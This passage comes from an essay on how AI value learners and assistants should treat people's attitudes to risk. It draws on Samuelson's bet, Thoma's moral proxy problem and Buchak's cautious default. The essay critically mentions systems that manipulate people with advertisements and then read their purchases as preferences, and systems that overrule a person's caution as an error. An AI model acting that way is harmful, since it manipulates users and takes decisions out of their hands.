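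As an example of the abuse, suppose a company asks users how much it would have to pay them to accept a 1% risk of losing $100 through a new feature. Users who value money linearly and otherwise fit the 1992 parameters would ask for about $9. The company could attribute $8 of this to loss aversion and the overweighting of small risks, and conclude that $1 is enough. Its calculation would be correct, and the users' choices could not disprove the claim that their objection was mostly bias.

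The company might be less eager to correct users' enthusiasm for unlikely gains. The same users would pay about $5.50 for a 1% chance of gaining $100, and a consistent correction would reduce that price to $1 too. Developers could make selective correction harder by publishing the correction rule before they collect answers and applying it to praise and objections alike. They could also keep the original answers so that others can check how much the correction changed the result.

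Taking choices at face value does not prevent abuse either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they like the products. To detect this, a system needs to estimate what people wanted before it influenced them. But inferring what people want separately from what they choose can also justify taking control away from them. If a system infers that someone pursues her own goals badly, it can often achieve more of them by making her decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination. A system that labelled an Allais chooser's caution an error could therefore have reason to overrule her, and if she valued security, it would take away something she wanted.

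## Whether attitudes to a single gamble should govern many choices made on someone's behalf

A system that respects a person's caution about one risky bet still has to decide how widely to apply it. She may never see another bet like it, but a system that manages her money may make thousands of small decisions for her, and a company may run the same system for millions of people. Caution that is sensible in one choice can become expensive when a system repeats it across many.

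### Samuelson's bet

In 1963 Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague, over lunch, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a series of a hundred such bets (retold in Thoma 2019, *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*).

Loss aversion can explain the refusal. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and value is otherwise linear in money, one bet is worth

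0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5.

A hundred independent bets have an expected gain of $5,000. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. A learner that refused all hundred bets because he had refused one would give up that expected gain.

The learner could make this mistake even if it estimated his loss aversion perfectly, because the error comes from valuing the bets one at a time. Two of the bets together give a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. With the same λ of 2.25, the pair is worth 37.5, so he should accept it.

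If losses really hurt him, how he learns the results also matters. A hundred bets are worth −1,250 to him if he learns each result separately and feels every loss, but almost 5,000 if he learns only the total. A system could therefore respect his loss aversion and still take the bets, provided he agreed to see only the total.

Samuelson proved that his colleague's two answers violate expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, he would rather skip the last one, so 99 bets must be better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none, so he should refuse the whole series. Without the assumption about wealth, the two answers can be consistent with the theory. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan,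 2024) cites later examples in which a person who maximises expected utility refuses one bet but accepts many.

If the assumption holds, the colleague has to change one of his answers, but the theory does not determine which. He could accept single bets or refuse the hundred. Rabin's theorem is a good reason to accept single bets, since refusing them at every level of wealth would commit him to refusing far better bets.

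Buchak's theory permits both of his answers. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally values one bet at −$25, but would accept any series of three or more and values a series of a hundred at over $4,000. Thoma argues that this defence of caution about single bets is weaker than it looks, because people face small risks all their lives, such as taking an unreliable train or trying a new place for lunch. A person who planned for all these risks together and kept to the plan would choose almost as expected utility theory recommends. If she considered each risk on its own instead, she would keep refusing and miss a nearly certain gain that she would have accepted as a single offer.

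### When repetition does not help

The argument for taking the bets depends on their being independent. If one coin decided all hundred bets, the colleague would have an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000, which is worth −1,250 with a λ of 2.25. If there is even a 10% chance that all the bets share one coin, the chance of an overall loss rises from 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 20, though the series is still attractive on average. Investments that seem unrelated can fall together in a crash.

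He also has to be able to keep playing. Someone who starts with $300 and must stop when it runs out has about a 24% chance of going broke before the hundredth bet. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a more extreme case, in which you stake everything you have on each toss of a coin. Heads returns three times your stake and tails returns nothing. If you maximise expected money, you accept every time. After ten tosses you have, on average, almost 58 times what you started with, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything at all.

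Bets on a share of someone's wealth can harm them without ever bankrupting them. Suppose each bet is equally likely to increase wealth by 50% or reduce it by 40%. The average gain is 5%, yet one win and one loss leave only 90% of the original sum. Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that most people who keep taking a bet like this lose money. A system that reinvests everything a person owns is taking bets of this kind.

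Finally, some choices come only once. A patient choosing whether to have a dangerous operation cannot rely on later operations to average out a bad result. Small everyday risks may also do little to offset it, because their stakes are much lower.

### Whose choice the machine is making

Each user may face a choice only once, while the company that designs the system faces it thousands of times. This raises what Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem, which is whether a machine that is not itself morally responsible should stand in for each user or for those who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators.

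In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first. Choosing the first looks unreasonable, however, if a designer has to settle a hundred independent cases of this kind in the same way. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is about 1 in 2,300.

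How soon always playing safe becomes unreasonable depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three, so the riskier choice saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred cases, always taking the risk would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always playing safe. That chance would fall to 1% only after roughly 27,000 cases. A designer who wants to justify risk neutrality by its nearly certain results therefore has to check how often the choice will arise.

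In another example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. There is only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

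These figures assume that the car's estimates are right, and errors shared by many copies of a system do not average out. If the software underestimates the risk of a crash by half, it does so in every car, and changing lanes kills 400 people on average instead of 200.

Thoma concludes that a machine acting for its user should sometimes be cautious, perhaps through adjustable risk settings, while one acting for designers or regulators should be neutral about risk. Most AI systems already maximise the expected value of some objective, so their designers have in effect chosen risk neutrality, usually without discussing it. Thoma argues that users and designers cannot avoid the problem by sharing responsibility, because they would first have to agree whether they were deciding about one case or thousands.

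She finds problems either way. Letting each user's attitude decide will almost certainly make the total result worse, and designers will have knowingly caused this. If the designers' view decides instead, companies or governments impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people disagree, and users live with the results of choices they would not have made. Users may also feel responsible for harm their own machine causes, even if they had no control over its settings.

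The rescue example may make caution seem more justified than it is, because the coordinator's own life is not at risk. Suppose one person is in danger at the first accident and three at the second, and none of the four knows beforehand which accident they will be in. Always going to the first accident gives each person a 25% chance of rescue, and always going to the second gives each 37.5%. Even a very cautious person should prefer the second policy, because caution is no reason to want a smaller chance of surviving. The coordinator's caution is about how many people are saved in one incident, and the people in danger need not share it. This argument is weaker when people know which position they will be in. For example, a pedestrian who never travels by car has reason to object if cars always change lanes.

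When the risk is to a user's own money, the designer's view is harder to defend. Suppose a company takes Samuelson's bet once for each of its million customers. Together they gain about $50 million, but around half of them lose $100, and the winners' gains don't help them. If the company pooled the results, each customer would almost certainly receive within 50 cents of $50, and even a cautious customer would be glad to take part. Without pooling, the nearly certain total doesn't justify taking the gamble for a customer who would refuse it.

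### When the system does not know a person's attitude

A system that acts for its users may have to choose before it has learned how cautious they are. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), proposes a default for people choosing for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know. In one example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, because you may not expose him to a risk he might not accept.

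Her rule is to follow the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to adopt the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. She treats tastes differently. If you don't know someone's taste in ice cream, the fact that most people like chocolate is a reason to buy them chocolate, but the fact that most people would accept a risk isn't enough reason to take it for a stranger when a sizeable minority would not.

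A system would need numbers to apply the rule. Suppose great relief has a utility of 10, mild pain 5, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. A risk-neutral person chooses heat if the chance of a spasm is above 45%. If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, the rule recommends heat only if that chance is above 64%. If r(p) = p³ is also reasonable, the threshold rises to 74%. Buchak accepts that we may be unable to say precisely which attitudes are reasonable, so designers would have to decide where the limit is.

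Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) surveys the objections. Buchak's rule assumes that a person can complain if you take too much risk for them but not if you take too little, and she does not explain why in her 2017 paper. She later suggested that choosing for someone resembles dividing benefits among their possible future selves, with priority for the worst off. But that would support caution even when you know the person is willing to take the risk, and her rule forbids caution in that case. In a talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for cases where you know the person's attitude to risk and cases where you don't.

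Caution may also be the wrong default for someone whose options are all bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that you may sometimes take a risk for another person even when it lowers the expected value, for example when a gamble is their only chance of a minimally decent life. Others argue that people in this position most need protection from further loss. An AI system cannot settle this disagreement with a general preference for safety, and should at least find out how bad the safe option is.

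How people choose for others offers little guidance. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to what they chose on those others' behalf. Whether they were more or less cautious for others than for themselves varied by setting.

Even when a system knows a person's attitude to risk, the case for following it depends on why the person holds it. Thoma imagines a patient who values every year of life equally. One treatment would certainly shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so the average loss is 1.8 years. She would take the first, but her doctor chooses the second, and she loses no years. If she values security for its own sake, the doctor has deprived her of something she wanted. But if caution is only her way of pursuing a long life,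 as Buchak's theory implies, she has everything she wanted, and it is less clear that the doctor wronged her.

Thoma adds that a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act for her. A value learner that infers her risk function from her own choices therefore still lacks information about how she wants it to choose on her behalf, which she could provide if asked.

Following everyone's attitude at once can also mean giving up a certain gain. Suppose a coin toss gives one person $200 and costs another $100 on heads, and does the reverse on tails. If both have r(p) = p² and value every dollar equally, each values the gamble at −$25 and refuses it. Yet together they would gain $100 however the coin landed, and could split it. Applying Buchak's cautious default to everyone does not avoid such problems. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that her approach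 can recommend one option when everyone prefers another, and can recommend options that are certain to distribute benefits less well.

If a system applies the default to everything it expects to do for a person, rather than to each decision separately, it can protect her from serious losses without making her forgo as many small gains, as with Samuelson's bets.

### Norms that fit the role

All these proposals assume that the system should act on somebody's attitude to risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start instead from the system's role. They think that the people an assistant affects should negotiate the standards for a good assistant, and that the assistant should meet those standards but need not maximise anyone's inferred utility. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants and does not assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When a choice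 is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also considers other people's interests.

They still accept that a learned reward function can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. A general assistant would also have to learn each user's preferences, but these would inform how it helps without fully determining what it does.

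This approach explains why one person's refusal of a single bet should not automatically become a rule for everything a system does. But it does not remove Thoma's problem, because whoever writes the norms for all self-driving cars is choosing for thousands of similar cases and has to decide how much the total number of deaths should count. Setting norms can make that decision public and let the people at risk take part in it. Norms also leave many choices open, and for those the system still needs to know what its user wants.

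A financial assistant mostly takes risks with one person's money, and many of those risks recur. It should therefore ask her how she feels about the range of possible results for her savings as a whole, instead of inferring a rule from each small gamble she refuses. Suppose she could buy a $30 warranty on each of 40 appliances, and each appliance has a 10% chance of needing a $200 repair. The warranties would cost $1,200 in total. Repairs would cost $800 on average, with about a 90% chance of costing no more than $1,200. An assistant could reasonably skip the warranties if she has enough savings to cover a run of bad luck. Before taking a series of investment risks for the same reason, it would have to check whether the investments could all fail together.

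A medical assistant often helps with a single decision in which the patient's own life is at stake. If 1,000 patients took the riskier treatment in Thoma's example, they would lose about 1,800 years of life in total instead of 2,000, but about 100 of them would lose 18 years each. A health service might count the 200 years saved in favour of funding that treatment. An assistant advising one patient should explain both options and let her choose. If she can't choose, it should follow her known wishes about such risks, and use a cautious default only if none are known and the safe option is tolerable.

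A driving assistant puts other people at risk, so its user's attitude to risk should count for less. In her talk on the moral proxy problem, Thoma points out that overruling someone to protect others is not usually paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have self-driving cars follow the rules of the road, and regulators could also limit the danger to pedestrians and not let users relax those limits. Within them, the car can still learn from its passenger whether she would rather set off early for the airport or risk missing her flight.
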